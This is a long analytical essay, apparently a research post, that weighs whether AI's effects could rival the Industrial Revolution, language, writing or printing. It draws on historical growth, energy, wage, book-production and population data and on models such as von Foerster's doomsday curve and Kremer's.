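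Energy capture covers food, animal feed, fuel and raw materials, in kilocalories per person per day. Morris started from rough figures that the geoscientist Earl Cook had published in 1971 for typical societies, such as early farmers and nineteenth-century industrial workers. He then adjusted them using more detailed evidence, including fuel statistics, crop yields and traces of ancient pollution in ice cores. For Britain in 1800 he arrived at 38,000 kilocalories, of which about 25,000 came from wood and other plant material outside the diet and only 7,000 from fossil fuels. Americans in 2000 used 230,000, so the score for 1800 is

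250 × 38,000 / 230,000 ≈ 41 points

War-making capacity has no natural unit. Morris defines it as destructive power, which depends on how many fighters a society can field, the range and force of their weapons, how quickly they can move, how well they can defend and supply themselves, and less tangible things such as morale. He compared armies on many such points. A British rifle of 1900, for example, normally fired 20 to 30 rounds a minute, while the American M16 could fire at least 700. From these comparisons he judged Western forces in 2000 to be 50 times as powerful as those of 1900, which gives 1900 a score of 5. He called this a "guesstimate" and thought a ratio of 100 about as plausible. He gives 0.5 points to Britain's era in 1800 and 0.12 to Rome at its height.

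### How much larger was the later gain?

Muehlhauser compares the change after industrialisation with the largest change before it. He estimates that world life expectancy changed by perhaps 5 years in the pre-industrial era, and that by 2000 it had risen to about 36 years above its pre-industrial peak, a change about seven times as large. The table shows the same comparison for output, energy and war, using DeLong's and Morris's figures. It omits poverty and democracy because their early values are largely assumptions.

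| Marker | Lowest and highest, 1000 BCE to 1800 | Value in 2000 | Later gain ÷ earlier range | Highest ÷ lowest before 1800 | Value in 2000 ÷ value in 1800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy (years) | 25–30 | 66 | 7 | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| Output per person (1990 dollars) | 89–195 | 6,539 | 60 | 2.2 | 34 |
| Output per person, without the new-goods adjustment | 331–722 | 6,103 | 14 | 2.2 | 8.5 |
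| Energy capture, leading Western region (kilocalories a day) | 20,000–38,000 | 230,000 | 11 | 1.9 | 6.1 |
| War-making, leading Western region (points) | 0.03–0.5 | 250 | 530 | 17 | 500 |

In every row, the change after 1800 is much larger than the change before it, with ratios ranging from 7 to 530. The largest ratio, 530, is for the marker with the weakest measurements. DeLong's adjustment for new goods alone raises the ratio for output from 14 to 60. I would not read much into any single ratio, but the main finding would hold even if all of them were halved or doubled.

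Muehlhauser also looked for other events of comparable impact. He estimates that the Black Death killed 9.7% of the world's population and Genghis Khan's conquests 9.5%, but neither permanently changed the trend in any of his markers, and neither did the fall of the western Roman Empire. The start of farming is the best candidate, but it happened too long ago for comparable data. His finding therefore covers only recorded history, in which nothing matched the change after 1800. He assumes for convenience that the Industrial Revolution was the main cause of that change, but warns that this is "quite plausibly wrong".

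### What makes a good marker?

Morris lists six requirements for a trait. It should be relevant, mean the same thing in different cultures, and be independent of the other traits. It should also be documented well enough, experts should roughly agree on what the evidence shows, and it shouldn't take too long to calculate. A few of these requirements matter more than the rest for deciding whether a change is unprecedented.

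A measurement first needs a long record, because we can't tell whether a rate of change is unprecedented without knowing the earlier rates. Polity IV does not meet this requirement for anything before 1800. The units should also stay comparable over time. A kilocalorie was the same in ancient Rome as in modern America, but a dollar of output is harder to compare once most spending goes on things the Romans could not buy. Muehlhauser rejected patents partly because they have had no continuous meaning over thousands of years.

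A marker should have no ceiling. The share of people living in democracies cannot exceed 100%, so once most people live in one, even a huge political improvement would barely raise it. The share in extreme poverty has the same problem at zero. A marker that captured the last great change may therefore have little room left to capture one caused by AI. Morris avoided this problem by letting scores rise above the 1,000 points available in 2000, and he thought the West had already passed that total by 2010.

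Finally, one should choose the marker before knowing the result. Muehlhauser could not do this, because he already knew that life had changed after 1800. He reduced the risk of picking measures to fit that result by starting from aspects of well-being and by explaining what he left out, such as adult height, which he could not confidently estimate for the world. He thought the share of people not enslaved might be the best measure of political freedom, but he gave up trying to estimate it. He suspected that it would have followed the other markers less closely, at least until about 1900. The six markers may therefore agree so closely partly because they are the ones for which records exist.

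The six measurements are also related, since richer societies tend to use more energy, live longer and build stronger armies. Six curves bending at about the same time are better evidence than one, but weaker than six independent results would be.

### Charts that flatten the past

In *How Sharp a Turn Did Humans Take in the Industrial Revolution?*, Freitas-Groff worried that Muehlhauser's charts could make steady exponential growth look abrupt. Suppose a quantity grows at a constant rate, doubling every century for 3,000 years. On a chart with a linear scale, half of the total rise comes in the last century, and the first 2,000 years stay within a thousandth of the chart's height from the bottom. Someone looking at the chart would probably see a long stagnation and then an explosion.

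A logarithmic axis solves this problem because every doubling takes up the same height, so steady growth makes a straight line. Muehlhauser's markers still bend sharply on such an axis, sometime between 1800 and 1870. In DeLong's preferred series, output per person doubled about once in the five centuries before 1800 and then five times in the next two. Steady growth can't explain that, but gradual acceleration might, so Roodman's test of whether 1820 was surprising includes acceleration in its baseline.

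Freitas-Groff's second concern is that slow growth in the distant past could have gone undetected, because errors probably get larger the further back we look. The early part of the line would then look too flat, and a better axis wouldn't fix that.

Morris's series have a different bias, because they follow only the leading regions. His Western "core" was in Britain in 1800 and in the United States by 2000. In the Eastern core, energy capture went from 36,000 kilocalories around the Yangzi delta in 1800 to 104,000 in Japan in 2000. That is less than a threefold rise, compared with sixfold in the West. The Eastern war-making score in 1800 was 0.12, lower than a century earlier and no higher than Rome's. Following the leaders suited Morris's question about Western dominance, but a world average would have risen less steeply, as Muehlhauser expected for energy.

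### Was the past as flat as incomes suggest?

DeLong now objects to the way people use flat incomes. His paper *The False Calm Before Steam* responds to the economist Steven Landsburg, who had written that "nothing happened" for the first 99,800 years or so of modern humanity. On Malthus's account, better farming mostly produced more people, each about as poor as before, so income per person would stay flat however much technology improved.

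To capture the improvement, DeLong multiplies average income by the square root of population:

*H* = *y* × √*P*

where *H* is an index of the world's useful technology, *y* is income per person and *P* is population. If the population quadruples and incomes stay the same, *H* doubles. The square root is a compromise. Feeding more people from limited resources takes better technology, so population should count for something, but extra people also supply extra labour, so it should not count in full. DeLong says that he would not die on the hill of that exact power.

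The choice of measurement makes a large difference. People who call the period from the year 1 to 1800 stagnant are relying on income per person, which rose by a factor of 1.8 in DeLong's 1998 figures. Population rose by a factor of 5.3 over the same period, so the index *H* rose by a factor of 4.1 and total output by a factor of 9.5.

The index also moves the break to about 1870. DeLong, who calls his figures guesses, estimates that the index grew 0.056% a year from 800 to 1500, 0.17% from 1500 to 1770, 0.33% from 1770 to 1870, and at least 2.1% since. The growth rate roughly tripled after 1500, only doubled during the classic Industrial Revolution and its aftermath, and then rose more than sixfold after 1870. The industrial era as a whole still looks extraordinary, but the decades of Watt's steam engine and the first cotton mills don't stand out much from the centuries before them.

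Morris likewise rejects the claim that little happened between the invention of farming and the factory. He estimates that energy capture in the West rose from 4,000 kilocalories in 14,000 BCE to 31,000 under the early Roman Empire. Most of the gain went into housing, fuel and goods rather than food, so a measure of diet would miss it. Muehlhauser's charts begin in 1000 BCE and so omit about three-fifths of the rise, which took place over the previous 13,000 years or so.

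I think DeLong's objection is right about technology but does little to weaken Muehlhauser's finding about living standards, since most people in 1700 were still very poor. The right measure depends on whether the claim is about what humanity could do or how people lived.

### How fast was growth at the time?

World series with one value every fifty years can't show how fast the change felt, but Britain has much better data. In *British Economic Growth, 1688–1959*, Deane and Cole (1962) used national income accounts to describe the whole economy instead of concentrating on spectacular industries such as cotton. They estimated that growth was rapid in the early nineteenth century. In the 1980s, the economic historians Nicholas Crafts and C. Knick Harley argued that these estimates were much too high.

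*The Sources of British Economic Growth since the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2019) compares old and new estimates of growth. The old estimate of output growth for 1801–1830, based on Deane and Cole, was 2.7% a year, and the new one is 1.62%. Deane and Cole had exaggerated growth by using an unsuitable price index to correct money incomes for inflation. The estimate of growth in labour productivity, or output for a given amount of work, fell by a larger proportion, from 1.3% a year to 0.29%. Over a thirty-year working life, productivity would have risen by 47% at the old rate and 9% at the new one.

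Crafts also estimates total factor productivity, the part of growth that increases in labour and capital do not explain. Economists often treat it as a rough measure of technical progress. The calculation is

output growth = α × capital growth + (1 − α) × labour growth + productivity growth

where α is the share of income that goes to capital, here 0.4. For 1800–1830, capital grew by 1.59% a year and hours worked by 1.33%. Together they account for 0.4 × 1.59 + 0.6 × 1.33 = 1.43 points of the 1.62% growth in output, which leaves only 0.19% for productivity. The old estimate was 1.3%.

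| Period in Britain | Output growth (% a year) | Growth in output per hour | Growth in total factor productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1780 | 0.85 | −0.01 | 0.05 |
| 1780–1800 | 1.48 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| 1800–1830 | 1.62 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| 1830–1856 | 2.36 | 1.11 | 0.46 |
| 1856–1873 | 2.38 | 2.06 | 1.34 |

The fastest productivity growth in this table comes a generation after the usual end date of the Industrial Revolution. Crafts describes a slow acceleration without any take-off. He finds this unsurprising because the new machines affected only a small part of the economy, and steam had barely begun to raise national productivity by 1830. He instead calls a recent slowdown unprecedented in British history. Growth in output per hour fell from about 2% a year before the 2007–2008 financial crisis to almost nothing in the following decade.

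Later data have mostly supported the lower estimates. In *Productivity Growth during the Industrial Revolution* (2014), Crafts concluded from new employment data that productivity in industry had grown faster than scholars of the 1980s believed. Estimates for the whole economy hardly changed.

### An earlier start

In *Six Centuries of British Economic Growth*, Crafts and Mills (2016) looked for breaks in the trend of annual output from 1270 to 1913. They found that output per person had no trend growth before the 1660s and then went through two significant accelerations, one before the Industrial Revolution and one after it.

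Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, put the start of productivity growth in England at about 1600. Their method relies on wages and population, which are among the best-recorded economic quantities over such a long period. With a fixed amount of land, each extra worker adds less to output, so a larger population should push wages down. In its simplest form,

ln *W* = constant + ln *A* − α ln *L*

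where *W* is the real wage, *L* is the number of workers, *A* is productivity, and α now measures how strongly crowding reduces wages. Once we know α, any rise in wages that population can't explain must come from productivity.

The Black Death makes it possible to estimate α. Between 1300 and 1450, plagues halved England's population, and real wages rose substantially. The population then recovered and wages fell, until by 1630, Bouscasse and colleagues note, both were almost exactly where they had been in 1300. If productivity had improved in between, the same number of people would have earned more. After 1630, the earlier relationship between population and wages no longer held, and wages rose even though the population was not shrinking.

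Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that productivity grew by about 2% per *decade* between 1600 and 1800, and by 5% per decade between 1810 and 1860. At those rates, productivity would take about 350 and 140 years to double, respectively. The size of the speed-up depends on the model. Their model allows land to become less important as coal replaced wood, and without that assumption they would find a much larger break in 1810.

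The rates also changed between versions of the paper. The 2021 abstract, quoted on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, gave 4% per decade for 1600–1810. A March 2023 draft gave 3% per decade up to 1760 and 6% from 1770. The starting date of 1600 has stayed the same. So there is reasonable evidence that growth began well before the factories, but it is less certain how much they sped it up.

### Why didn't workers notice sooner?

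The economic historian Robert Allen found that wages, where most people would have looked for signs of an economic revolution, lagged well behind output in the early nineteenth century. He called this period "Engels' pause", after Friedrich Engels, who had accused industrialists of growing rich on their workers' misery. In the most widely repeated version of the figures, output per worker rose 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose 12%.

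Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth during the Industrial Revolution*, thinks this overstates the gap between output growth and wage growth. He says Allen's method should have given output growth of 39%, and that Allen's own wage series rose by 18%. Other wage series show gains of 35% or 46.5% over the same years. When Crafts combined Allen's wages with the newer output data, he found that output per worker rose by 15.9% between 1770 and 1820 and real earnings by 11.6%. A wider gap opened after 1820 but had mostly closed by 1850. On these figures, workers gained little in the first fifty years mainly because output per worker grew slowly.

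Allen and Crafts also disagree about labour's share of national income. Allen estimated that it fell from about 56% in 1800 to 44% in 1860, while Crafts estimated that it rose to 60%. The estimates differ mainly because Allen adjusted wages for the cost of what workers bought, while Crafts adjusted them for the price of everything Britain produced, including cloth, which was rapidly getting cheaper. Crafts's method seems right for measuring shares of income, and Allen's for measuring how well workers lived.

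Population growth makes the small rise in wages more impressive. Britain's population grew by 1.13% a year between 1770 and 1820, about three times as fast as in the previous seventy years. Crafts calculates that in earlier centuries this growth would have cut real wages by about a quarter. Bouscasse and colleagues attribute the pause in wage growth to the rapid rise in population. Someone watching wages alone would have seen almost no change, but wages and population together would have shown that the old limit on living standards was beginning to weaken when Malthus described it in 1798.

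### When did the markers bend?

Muehlhauser places the bends in most of his world markers between about 1800 and 1880. He suggests that the delay arose because industry took time to spread beyond Britain and western Europe, and because even in Britain it usually took decades to improve ordinary people's lives. Life expectancy, for example, began to rise in the first industrial countries in the early nineteenth century but stayed low elsewhere.

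In DeLong's estimates, growth in world output per person sped up after either 1800 or 1850, depending on whether the figures are adjusted for new goods. Both versions are defensible. With the adjustment, which DeLong prefers, output per person rose by 9% between 1650 and 1700, 9% between 1700 and 1750, 10% between 1750 and 1800, and 54% between 1800 and 1850. Without it, growth between 1800 and 1850 was only 9%. The early growth rates are so regular that they probably reflect DeLong's method more than history.

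These series did not exist in 1830. Deane and Cole published their estimates in 1962, DeLong in 1998 and Morris in 2010, and economists were still revising English productivity growth in the 2020s. People at the time could follow narrower quantities, such as prices. Between 1801 and 1840, the price of British exports fell by 44% relative to imports, as textiles became much cheaper. A cloth merchant could have noticed the falling prices long before world life expectancy rose.

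Because of the delay, flat world markers in AI's first years are weak evidence either way. They would probably stay flat for a while whether AI were the start of another industrial revolution or merely a useful new technology. Anyone who expects a great change should therefore say which marker will move first and by when. Otherwise, they could use the delay to explain away any disappointing data. Prices and other narrow markers will respond sooner, but many lesser inventions have also made something much cheaper.

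## How does AI compare with the great changes in human culture?

Here, a "cultural revolution" is a change in how people store, copy and build on knowledge, such as those brought by language, writing and printing. The Industrial Revolution, by contrast, changed how people made things. Some researchers consider cultural revolutions better precedents for AI than steam or electricity, since today's best-known AI systems learn from text and mostly produce text.

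Four markers allow a rough comparison: how fast someone can copy a piece of knowledge, what a copy costs, how many people it reaches, and how quickly knowledge accumulates. The last is probably the most important and certainly the hardest to measure. Knowledge has no unit, so researchers count things that should rise with it, such as books or new kinds of tools.

### Language and the ratchet

Songbirds, apes and some insects learn from one another, so culture in a loose sense is not unique to humans. Cumulative culture is much rarer. *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission* (Colagè and d'Errico, 2025) describes it as culture in which people keep adding to what they inherit, until they use things that no individual could have invented alone. Researchers call this the ratchet effect, because each generation keeps the earlier gains.

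Language presumably helps the ratchet work. A speaker can explain how to build a trap without building one, and the explanation takes only time. But speech reaches only the people within earshot, who then have to remember it. It leaves no fossils, so archaeologists have to use the objects people left behind to infer when it began.

In an older view, known as the "human revolution", modern behaviour appeared suddenly about 40,000 to 50,000 years ago. The anthropologist Richard Klein is its best-known defender. According to Stanford Magazine's *Suddenly Smarter*, he thinks this change made a bigger difference than the first cities or the internal combustion engine. He attributes the change to genetic mutations that altered the brain, according to *Regional patterns of diachronic technological change in the Howiesons Poort*. People with modern skeletons had already lived in Africa for more than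 50,000 years by then, and a late change in the brain would explain why they took so long to behave as we do.

McBrearty and Brooks (2000), in *The revolution that wasn't*, replied that there had been no such delay. They argued that archaeologists had concentrated on Europe and overlooked much of the evidence from Africa. Blades, bone tools, long-distance trade, pigment and decoration appear in the African Middle Stone Age, which lasted from about 300,000 to 40,000 years ago, many of them tens of thousands of years before the supposed revolution. They appear at sites far apart in place and time, which suggests that people assembled modern behaviour gradually.

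In 1988 Brooks and her husband, John Yellen, found a barbed bone point at Katanda, in what is now the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Discover reports that they first assumed the site's layers had been mixed up, because nobody expected to find such a tool in layers that old. Their team later dated the site to about 90,000 years ago. Comparable tools appeared in Eurasia only about 14,000 years ago.

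McBrearty and Tryon (2006) describe blades, grindstones and pigment from before 285,000 years ago in the Kapthurin Formation in Kenya. *Techno-Cultural Characterization of the MIS 5 (c. 105–90 Ka) Lithic Industries* dates the engraved ochre, shell beads and bone tools from Blombos Cave in South Africa to about 71,000 to 78,000 years ago. *90,000 year-old specialised bone technology in the Aterian Middle Stone Age* reports similar beads in Morocco from about 82,000 years ago or earlier. These are at least twice as old as the Kenyan beads Klein used in his case, which are about 40,000 years old and which Stanford Magazine described as apparently the earliest known jewellery.

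The late date still has some support. Archaeologists find far more symbolic objects from after about 45,000 years ago than from before. In *Rapid Increase in Production of Symbolic Artifacts after 45,000 Years Ago* (2024), Kelly, Mackie and Kandel concluded that the increase was real, even after they corrected for the longer time older objects have had to decay. This does not contradict McBrearty and Brooks, because people may have made the first beads very early and begun making them in large numbers much later.

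### How evenly did prehistoric knowledge accumulate?

Colagè and d'Errico listed 103 practices, from stone hammers to eyed needles, and dated each to when it first appears consistently in the archaeological record. Grouping these dates gives a rough rate at which the practices accumulated.

| Years ago | New practices | Average gap between them |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3 million (start of the list) | 7 | – |
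| 3.3 million to 600,000 | 11 | 245,000 years |
| 600,000 to 200,000 | 22 | 18,000 years |
| 200,000 to 100,000 | 11 | 9,000 years |
| 100,000 to 50,000 | 25 | 2,000 years |
| 50,000 to 6,000 | 27 | 1,600 years |

Most of the acceleration came before the supposed revolution, and the average gap hardly changes at 50,000 years ago. But there were two bursts that the average doesn't show. Twenty of the practices, including bows, bone awls and fish traps, date from between 80,000 and 64,000 years ago, and another 19 date from between 50,000 and 40,000 years ago. Only the custom of covering the dead with stones falls between the two bursts. So the list supports neither a single revolution nor smooth progress.

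These counts depend on how finely archaeologists divide practices. Seven of the 19 practices in the later burst are kinds of art, such as carving and painting with several colours, and someone else might have counted them as one or two. Poor preservation could also distort the dates. Colagè and d'Errico found no significant link between a practice's age and how well its traces survive, but they could only test practices that had left some trace.

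Scerri and Will (2023), in *The revolution that still isn't*, also doubt that progress was gradual. In the African evidence they review, innovations appear at different times in different regions and last for different periods, with long stretches when little changed. They think people had broadly similar mental abilities throughout, and that population size and contact between populations strongly affected whether a new skill lasted. On this account, many millennia passed before enough people were connected for the ratchet to work reliably.

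A cultural burst can also happen without an outside cause. In *Game-Changing Innovations*, Kolodny, Creanza and Feldman (2016) built a mathematical model of culture in which some innovations depend on others. The model produced rare, dramatic bursts separated by smaller changes, without any change in the climate, the brain or the species. Klein's mutation is therefore not needed to explain such a burst, though the model does not rule it out.

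The date of language is even less certain. Colagè and d'Errico estimated the simplest kind of teaching that could have passed on each practice. A learner can pick up some skills by watching from a distance, while others need an explanation of something that is not happening at the time. They scored 19 ways of passing on knowledge for every practice and revised about 12% of the scores after consulting specialists. They concluded that people were explaining things openly, perhaps with both gestures and words, by 600,000 years ago, and that the turning point for modern language came between 200,000 and 100,000 years ago. This inference is reasonable, but it depends on experts' judgment of what a prehistoric learner would have found hard.

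### Writing took five thousand years to reach most people

Writing began in Mesopotamia around 3200 BCE. It let people keep more knowledge than anyone could remember and send it to people they would never meet. Copying was still slow and expensive, because the hundredth copy of a text took a scribe as much work as the first.

Writing also reached very few people for most of its history. By the usual estimates, about 12% of the world's adults could read and write in 1820, and literacy did not reach a majority until the middle of the twentieth century. Wide literacy therefore came about five thousand years after the invention of writing.

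Long before then, writing affected many people who could not read, because a small number of scribes could keep the tax records and laws of a whole state. The number of direct users can therefore be a poor measure of a cultural technology's influence. It might overstate AI's influence if many people use AI for things that make little difference.

### Printing, measured in books and cities

Johannes Gutenberg was printing with movable type in Mainz by about 1450. A printer needed a long time to set the type for a book, but could then print hundreds of copies of each page in a day. Within fifty years, printers had set up presses in more than 200 European towns, and the price of books had fallen by about two-thirds.

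In 2009, the economic historians Eltjo Buringh and Jan Luiten van Zanden published estimates of Western European book production. They estimated manuscript production from the surviving copies, allowing for losses, and printed book production by multiplying the number of editions by the average print run. The manuscript figures are less certain because so many manuscripts have disappeared.

| Period | Estimated books produced | Average per year |
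|---|---|---|
| 1301–1400 (manuscripts) | 2.7 million | 27,000 |
| 1401–1500 (manuscripts) | 5.0 million | 50,000 |
| 1454–1500 (printed) | 12.6 million | 270,000 |
| 1501–1550 (printed) | 79 million | 1.6 million |
| 1551–1600 (printed) | 138 million | 2.8 million |
| 1751–1800 (printed) | 629 million | 12.6 million |

The level of production after 1500 was clearly unprecedented in Western Europe, and for a few decades the rate of growth was too. Buringh and van Zanden estimate that scribes made about 13,600 manuscripts in the sixth century, so manuscript production doubled about every 105 years between then and the fifteenth century. Between the first two periods of printing in the table, annual output doubled about every 19 years. Growth then slowed, and from the late sixteenth century to the late eighteenth output doubled only about every 92 years, close to the medieval rate.

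Book production measures copying well, but it measures the accumulation of knowledge only indirectly. Early printers sold many Bibles and ancient classics, which added no new knowledge, although scholars who could afford more books could compare them more easily.

Economists had found no sign of the printing press in national productivity or income per person, so Jeremiah Dittmar's *Information Technology and Economic Change* (2011) used a narrower measure, the growth of cities. Dittmar compared cities that had a press by 1500 with similar cities that did not. The cities with presses had not been growing any faster beforehand, but between 1500 and 1600 they grew about 60% faster. At that rate, a city that would have grown by 20% without a press would have grown by 32% with one.

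Printers might have chosen cities that were about to prosper anyway. To account for this, Dittmar used each city's distance from Mainz. Printing spread outward from there, so nearby cities were more likely to get a press early, and he argued that being close to Mainz would not otherwise have helped a city in the sixteenth century. This comparison also indicated a large effect. It is good evidence that printing helped the cities that had it, but weaker evidence about Europe as a whole, because some of the extra people may have moved there from cities without presses.

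### AI as a cultural and social technology

In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) place large AI models in the same class as writing, print, markets, bureaucracies and democracies. These models, such as those behind chatbots, learn statistical patterns from huge collections of text, images or video. They argue that people should see the models as a new way to use information that other people have accumulated, rather than as intelligent agents.

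Ideas have to take some outward form, such as speech or a diagram, to get from one mind to another. The statistician Cosma Shalizi (2025) calls a technology cultural if it changes this process, as writing, printing and sound recording do. By this definition, a steam engine is not a cultural technology, even though it can transform a culture.

The social half concerns coordination. Someone buying tin does not need to know which mine has flooded, because the higher price already reflects the shortage. The price omits nearly everything about the tin trade, but buyers can still act on it. Farrell and colleagues think a large model does something similar with written culture. It compresses more text than anyone could read into a form that people can question and rearrange, though much is lost. On their account, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is indirectly dealing with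 thousands of earlier applicants.

This class is more useful for predicting the kinds of effects AI will have than their size. It suggests looking for disputes between people who produce information and those who distribute it, like the long-running ones between writers and publishers. It also suggests that people will have to work to establish safeguards, as they eventually did for print with editors, peer review and libel law. Farrell and colleagues leave open whether the models will make culture more uniform. The models are most accurate where their training data is plentiful, which favours common views, but people could also use several models with different perspectives to challenge one another.

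Classing AI as a cultural technology gives much less information about how large or fast its effects will be. Farrell and colleagues mention Wikipedia as a new cultural technology that may have limited effects, and print as one that helped to transform society, so the class is compatible with almost any outcome for AI. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether AI's consequences will be as great as those of print. Farrell and Shalizi restated the position in May 2026 in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay *AI as Social Technology*, and said they were not trying to predict the future. They see AI as another stage in a "Long Industrial Revolution" that has been reorganising society for two centuries. That makes AI important, but no one could test the claim with a growth rate.

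### Closer to language than to steam?

Steam engines added to people's physical strength, and writing added to their memory. In *Closer to Language than Steam*, Fang, Tao and Li (2025) argue that AI goes further than writing because it can also work with what it stores. They expect a broader and faster revolution than earlier ones.

They express the idea as an equation for the output of mental work:

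*P* = *A* · *C*^α · *K*^β · *E*^γ

Here *C* is people's mental capacity, *K* is the knowledge available to them, *E* is the effort they put in, and *A* covers everything else. The exponents, which add to 1, determine how much each input matters. Writing and printing raise *K*, whereas AI multiplies *C* and *E*. If all three exponents were one-third, doubling *K* would raise output by 26%, and an AI that doubled both *C* and *E* would raise it by 59%.

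Fang and colleagues say that a revolution occurs when AI's multiplier passes a threshold, but they do not estimate the multiplier or specify the threshold. Their equation therefore restates their claim without adding evidence for it. The equation also leaves out what made language so important. They write that AI can create new knowledge, but AI has no effect on *K* in their equation.

It is easy to see what would change if it did. Suppose that output adds to the stock of knowledge, as cumulative culture requires. The growth rate of knowledge is then

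growth rate of *K* = *A* · *C*^α · *E*^γ / *K*^(1−β)

A single improvement in *C* or *E* raises this rate immediately, but the rate falls again as *K* grows, because each addition is a smaller share of what people already know. Growth would surge and then slow, much as book production did after Gutenberg. It would stay at the higher rate only if capacity or effort kept rising, for instance because AI systems kept improving or people kept running more of them. The comparison with language therefore depends mainly on whether AI's contribution keeps growing, and less on whether AI works with words.

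Language is also an odd precedent for rapid change. Even supporters of a sudden human revolution allow thousands of years for it, and Scerri and Will's account would make the delay between ability and effect far longer. Fang and colleagues instead expect rapid change because OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT gained 100 million users within two months of its launch. ChatGPT spread much faster than literacy did, but partly because writing, printing and the internet had spread first. Its users could already read and already had computers or phones.

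AI has a clear advantage on the first three markers. It can produce a new explanation for each reader in seconds, usually at a very low price, and it reached a huge audience almost at once. This does not show that knowledge is accumulating at an unprecedented rate. Printing also did very well on all three markers, but its effect on knowledge took much longer to become clear.

### Systems that discover things and act

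Farrell and colleagues class AI with print as a cultural technology. Cultural technologies pass on and organise people's ideas, but they have always relied on people to come up with those ideas by perceiving the world, revising their beliefs about it and thinking of new goals. "Without innovation, there would be no point to imitation", Farrell and colleagues write. They argued in 2025 that large models were fundamentally different from intelligent agents and that making them larger would not change this, although they saw no reason in principle why some other artificial system could not have these human abilities.

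Some AI systems had already contributed to discoveries. Fang and colleagues describe how researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology trained a model in 2020 to recognise the features of a good antibiotic, then used it to search a large collection of chemical compounds. It picked out halicin, which killed several highly resistant bacteria and cleared infections in mice. People chose the problem and ran the laboratory tests, but they could not have learned from a library catalogue that halicin would work, because nobody had written it down.

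Newer AI systems are harder to classify as social technologies. In their 2026 essay, Farrell and Shalizi argue that models trained to do well on average will do worse in rare situations and with "anything genuinely novel". This may well be true of a chatbot answering an unusual letter to a government office, the kind of work they discuss. But AI systems proved famous mathematical conjectures in the same year, and a proof that mathematicians had failed to find for decades is about as novel as a text can be. Farrell and Shalizi say they set aside scientific uses, such as predicting the shapes of proteins, to bring out the similarities with other social technologies. That is a sensible limit for an essay about bureaucracy, but it excludes many of the cases that would test the classification.

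They could answer that their class was never limited to passing things on. A market produces prices that no buyer or seller knew beforehand, but nobody thinks this makes it a person. A bureaucracy acts on the world, and the law even treats some organisations as persons. An AI agent that answers email or books appointments for its user would then be a new kind of office rather than a new kind of mind. Mathematicians also build on what others have written, so an AI system's dependence on human texts does not by itself rule out discovery.

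This answer supports the label well, but it gives up the feature that made the class useful for forecasting, which is that markets and bureaucracies find and do new things through the people in them. If those people stopped thinking, prices would soon become meaningless and offices would stop working. An AI system that finds a proof, checks it and uses it in the next one relies on earlier people's work, but it may need very little from anyone living. The history of print offers no guidance about a technology that writes its own texts and acts on them.

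The classification therefore seems right for much of what people now do with AI, such as drafting letters, translating and summarising documents, but wrong, or at least incomplete, for systems that do research. Which of these matters more will depend on how much discovery still has to wait for people. Researchers had to test halicin in the laboratory and then in mice, and most sciences have steps like that, though mathematics has few. If those steps remain slow, AI could multiply ideas, as printing multiplied books, without a matching increase in tested knowledge. If AI systems can carry out the tests too, knowledge would for the first time accumulate without people doing most of the work, and even Yudkowsky's comparison with the origin of life would be harder to dismiss.

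## Does the record of world growth point to another jump?

Better ways of storing and sharing knowledge should eventually increase how much people produce. World output has grown far faster in recent centuries than in ancient times, and researchers describe this in two main ways. Hanson sees a few long periods of steady growth separated by jumps. Others see one continuous acceleration, in which growth speeds up as the world economy gets larger. Extending either pattern into this century implies extraordinary growth, so people who expect AI to transform the economy often cite them.

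### A forecast that came due in November 2026

In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues published an article in *Science* that predicted doomsday on Friday, 13 November 2026. They had fitted a curve to 2,000 years of population estimates, and on that date it reached infinity. Roodman thinks they chose a Friday the 13th as a joke, but the curve was a good description of the past. Its formula is

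population = *C* / (*D* − *t*)

where *t* is the date, *D* is doomsday and *C* is a constant. Whenever half the remaining time passes, the population doubles. The growth rate is 1/(*D* − *t*), so it rises as doomsday approaches.

Von Foerster and his colleagues chose this shape because people affect one another. Exponential growth requires no contact between people. If two separate groups each grow by 1% a year, their combined population also grows by 1% a year. But people in contact compete for land, which slows growth, and copy each other's inventions, which speeds it up. If copying matters more, a larger population will grow faster.

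*When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) derives the same curve from this kind of feedback. It assumes that productivity per person rises with population size, and simplifies the equation by treating the feedback as weak. That simplification fails near doomsday, when the feedback becomes enormous, but the full equation would reach infinity even sooner. The explosion therefore comes from the assumption that a growing population never stops speeding up its own growth, not from the simplification.

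The curve was accurate when it appeared. It implied growth of 1.5% a year in 1960, which matches the population figures in Roodman's paper. Growth then exceeded the curve's rate and peaked at 2.1% in 1968. After that it fell by half, while the curve's rate kept rising. From 3 billion people in 1960, the curve would have reached 12 billion in 2010 and 24 billion in 2018, but the actual population was 6.9 billion and 7.5 billion in those years. The Doomsday date has now passed, and a little over eight billion people are alive.

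The curve failed because, in the twentieth century, families in most of the world had fewer children as they became richer. For most of history, better farming had allowed more children to survive, and more people had produced more inventions. But births per woman fell from 4.97 in the early 1950s to 2.47 in the late 2010s. Von Foerster's 2,000 years of data could not have revealed this change, because it had not happened on a world scale before.

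### Kremer's explanation

In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer supplied an economic model for this pattern. In a simplified form, output *Y* depends on technology *A* and population *P*, with a fixed amount of land:

*Y* = *A* · *P*^α

Here α is less than 1, because each extra worker on the same land adds less than the one before. Income per person is therefore *A* / *P*^(1−α). If Malthus was right, population grows until income returns to subsistence, so *P*^(1−α) must rise in proportion to *A*. This gives

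growth rate of *P* = growth rate of *A* / (1 − α)

The last step is that any number of farmers can use the idea of a plough at once, though only one can use a particular plough. If each person is equally likely to think of something useful, twice as many people will improve technology twice as fast. The growth rate of *A* is then proportional to *P*, and so is the growth rate of population, as in von Foerster's curve.

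Kremer tested the model on population estimates going back a million years. According to *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), he found that the growth rate was roughly proportional to population size. In Roodman's notation, where the growth rate depends on size raised to the power *B*, exact proportionality means a *B* of 1. Kremer estimated *B* at 1.22 from data ending in 1960, just before population growth started to slow.

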